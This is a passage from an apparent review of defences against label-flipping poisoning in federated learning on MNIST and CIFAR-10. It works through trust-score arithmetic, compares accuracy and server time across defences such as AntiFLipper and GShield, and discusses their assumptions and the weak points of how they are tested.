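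In the tests, attackers swapped labels in pairs (0 with 1, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, 6 with 7, and 8 with 9). Suppose that early in training the global model reads 60 per cent of images correctly and mistakes the rest for the other digit in the pair. Honest clients then report an accuracy of 0.60 and attackers report 0.40. With 60 honest clients and 40 attackers, the average is 0.52. Each attacker loses about 0.0014 of its initial trust of 0.01, while each honest client gains about 0.0006.

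As the attackers' weight falls, the model improves and the gap grows. Once the model classifies 97 per cent of images correctly, the attackers report 3 per cent at most and lose more than their entire initial trust in a single round. AntiFLipper also depends on an honest majority, because if most clients were malicious, the model would learn the swapped labels, and the honest clients would report low accuracy and lose their trust.

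The table shows overall accuracy and how long the server took to combine the local models. FLAME groups similar updates and adds noise to the result. MultiKrum averages several of the updates that Krum scores as most central. The method by Tolpegin and colleagues uses principal component analysis to separate updates.

| Defence | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | Server time, CIFAR-10 (ms) |
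|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 51.9% | 54.0% | 47.2% | 51 |
| FoolsGold | 0.4% | 3.6% | 70.1% | 54 |
| Median | 96.1% | 95.7% | 63.9% | 660 |
| Trimmed mean | 96.2% | 95.6% | 63.8% | 642 |
| FLAME | 97.4% | 97.0% | 67.3% | 1,490 |
| MultiKrum | 97.5% | 96.7% | 32.9% | 687 |
| LFighter | 97.5% | 96.8% | 70.0% | 468 |
| Tolpegin and colleagues | 97.5% | 96.8% | 70.3% | 355 |
| AntiFLipper | 97.1% | 96.8% | 70.1% | 48 |

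AntiFLipper was about as accurate as the best of the others and much faster on the server. It was slightly faster than plain averaging, presumably because it had fewer models to average after excluding the attackers. But it moves detection to the clients, each of which has to run the global model on its own data every round. The time saved on the server may also matter little in practice, since even FLAME's 1.5 seconds is probably short compared with three passes of local training on a phone.

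The accuracy figures are averages over all rounds, not the finished model's accuracy, so a slow start lowers a defence's figure. On IID MNIST, AntiFLipper was 0.4 points behind the best defences. A ten-point gap in eight early rounds would account for the whole difference.

Plain averaging did badly here, although correct labels should still hold a small majority when 40 per cent are false. Averaging local models only approximates training on the combined data, so that majority may not be enough. An accuracy of about 52 per cent on MNIST fits a model that cannot distinguish the two digits in each pair, since guessing among all ten would give only 10 per cent.

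FoolsGold's accuracy of 0.4 per cent is stranger, because a model can score that far below guessing only if it has learned the swapped labels. Its loss was so high that it must have given the correct digit almost no probability. FoolsGold penalises similar updates, so with IID data it probably reduced the honest clients' weight more than the attackers'. Yet it was among the best defences on CIFAR-10 with the same attack and the same share of attackers. Rahman and colleagues used a different network and a fifth as many clients for CIFAR-10, so a result on one dataset may be a poor guide to results on another.

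### A flip that AntiFLipper would notice slowly

Swapping every label is the easiest attack for an accuracy-based defence to detect, because it makes almost all of the attacker's labels wrong. A client that only relabels its 7s as 1s still has correct labels on the other nine tenths of its data. If the global model is 97 per cent accurate, this client reports an accuracy of about 87 per cent.

Under the published rule, with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, each attacker loses about 0.0006 of its trust per round. An attacker takes about 17 rounds to fall below the threshold and several more to be excluded. This may be soon enough if training lasts 200 rounds.

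On CIFAR-10, however, the same threshold works much more slowly. With 20 clients, each starts with a trust of 0.05, five times as much as in the larger federation. If the model's accuracy is 70 per cent and four clients relabel one class, each of the four loses about 0.0003 of its trust per round. After the 100 rounds in the test, each would still have a trust of about 0.02. Their influence would have fallen by more than half, but the server would have excluded none of them.

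Low accuracy also does not prove that a client is malicious. An honest hospital whose patients are hard to diagnose might report 87 per cent when others report 97, and the rule would penalise it just as it penalises the client with false 7s. Good rounds never reduce the count of low-trust rounds. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the server may remove an honest client with persistently unusual data.

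AntiFLipper's main assumption, which the paper states openly, is that attackers cannot alter the training software or the accuracy report. AntiFLipper could not detect or penalise a client that falsely reported an accuracy close to the average. The assumption fits an attacker who has only corrupted a client's records, but if the attacker controls the device, special hardware or a cryptographic proof would need to protect the report.

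### GShield

AntiFLipper judges clients by the average of the current round. *GShield* (Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) instead has the server learn what normal updates look like during a safe phase at the start of training, when it assumes that no client is malicious. The server measures the cosine similarity between updates, finds the largest dense group and records the mean and variance of that group's similarity scores. After several rounds, it has a normal distribution that describes trusted behaviour. It then averages only the updates that fit this distribution.

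Suppose the trusted scores have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the server accepts any score within two standard deviations of the mean. It would accept an update scoring 0.75 and reject one scoring 0.55.

Although GShield claims no connection with immunology, its safe phase does the same job as the thymus. Like the 1994 algorithm, it needs a clean sample to learn from, but it models the normal region directly, as Stibor and colleagues recommended.

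Sameera K. M. and colleagues write that GShield needs no clean auxiliary data and no prior knowledge of attackers. The server holds no dataset of its own, but GShield assumes a period free of attackers, which is a kind of clean data. The server has no obvious way to verify this assumption. In the printed algorithm, compromised clients flip their labels from the first round, which conflicts with it.

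Honest clients with rare data are at risk even when the assumption of an attack-free safe phase holds. The server learns only from the largest dense group during that phase, so it leaves out their updates. It then compares their later updates with a profile built without them. GShield is designed to filter out "low-quality" updates as well as malicious ones, and an unusual but correct update could easily be classed as low-quality.

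The reported tests use targeted flips, in which attackers relabel one class as another, on both image and tabular data. The comparison includes FLAME, Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. According to the abstract, GShield improves accuracy on the targeted class by 43 to 65 per cent after detecting malicious and low-quality clients. Accuracy on that class is more informative than overall accuracy, but the figure could mean either percentage points or relative improvement. For example, a rise from 40 to 60 per cent is a gain of 20 percentage points, or 50 per cent relative to the starting value. The gain also does not show the final accuracy, which matters more to anyone relying on the model.

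### Paying clients to be honest

A Bayesian incentive mechanism from 2025 tries to discourage attacks by setting payments so that clients earn more from honest work than from cheating. It is Bayesian because the server does not know which clients are malicious and has to work with probabilities. Its reported accuracy on MNIST is 96.7 per cent when half of the clients flip labels.

Without an honest majority, the server needs another source of information about quality. The figure is also an overall accuracy, and a model with 99 per cent accuracy on nine digits and 76 per cent on the tenth would score about the same.

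Payments influence only clients who care about them. A competitor that wants to ruin the model may accept the loss of income, and a hospital with corrupted records may not know they need correcting.

These defences can be compared directly only on results from the same experiment, such as those in the AntiFLipper table. Their MNIST results come from different tests. The incentive mechanism reached 96.7 per cent with 50 per cent attackers, AntiFLipper 96.8 per cent on non-IID data with 40 per cent, and FLARE 91.7 per cent with 20 per cent. AntiFLipper's figure is an average over rounds in which every client took part and the attackers swapped all labels in pairs. In FLARE's test, only a tenth of the clients took part in each round, clients added noise and attackers used a different flip. GShield's result is a gain on one class, so it cannot be compared with these figures.

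### Easy data and weak attacks

Two reviews from 2025 address this problem. *SoK* compares attacks and defences in a common benchmark, and *Decoding FL Defenses* examines how researchers evaluate their methods. Easy datasets, mild differences between clients and weak attacks all weaken the tests described here.

MNIST is so easy that results on it don't separate good defences from poor ones. In the AntiFLipper tests on IID data, FLAME, MultiKrum, LFighter and the method by Tolpegin and colleagues all scored within a tenth of a percentage point of one another on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the same four scored between 33 and 70 per cent, and MultiKrum did worse than no defence.

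Defences can also lose accuracy when clients hold different data, and tests with only mild differences can miss this. On MNIST, changing from IID to moderately non-IID data lowered the accuracy of most defences by less than a point. On CIFAR-10, the same change lowered FLAME's accuracy from 67.3 to 37.8 per cent, while plain averaging reached 51.0 per cent. Tests by Dong and colleagues, which Alhawas and Rassam cite, show a similar pattern for robust aggregation. Immune-inspired defences will probably have the same difficulty. A useful test would include clients with data from only one or two classes and report their accuracy separately.

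Most tests also use an attack that follows one fixed rule. In *Defense strategies in federated learning against adversarial attacks*, Rezaei, Taheri and Nowroozi instead have the attacker select the labels whose corruption harms the model most, while trying to avoid detection. They report that this does more damage than conventional attacks. A defence may miss a client with a few well-chosen false labels even if it catches clients with thousands.

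Suppose a federation using AntiFLipper has 100 clients, 20 of them attackers, and each attacker flips only 2 per cent of its labels. When the global model's accuracy is 97 per cent, each attacker reports an accuracy of about 95 per cent and loses so little trust per round that it would stay above the threshold for more than 400 rounds, twice the length of the MNIST test. The harm those labels could do in that time depends on which ones the attacker flips, and a fixed swap of all ten digits does not test that.
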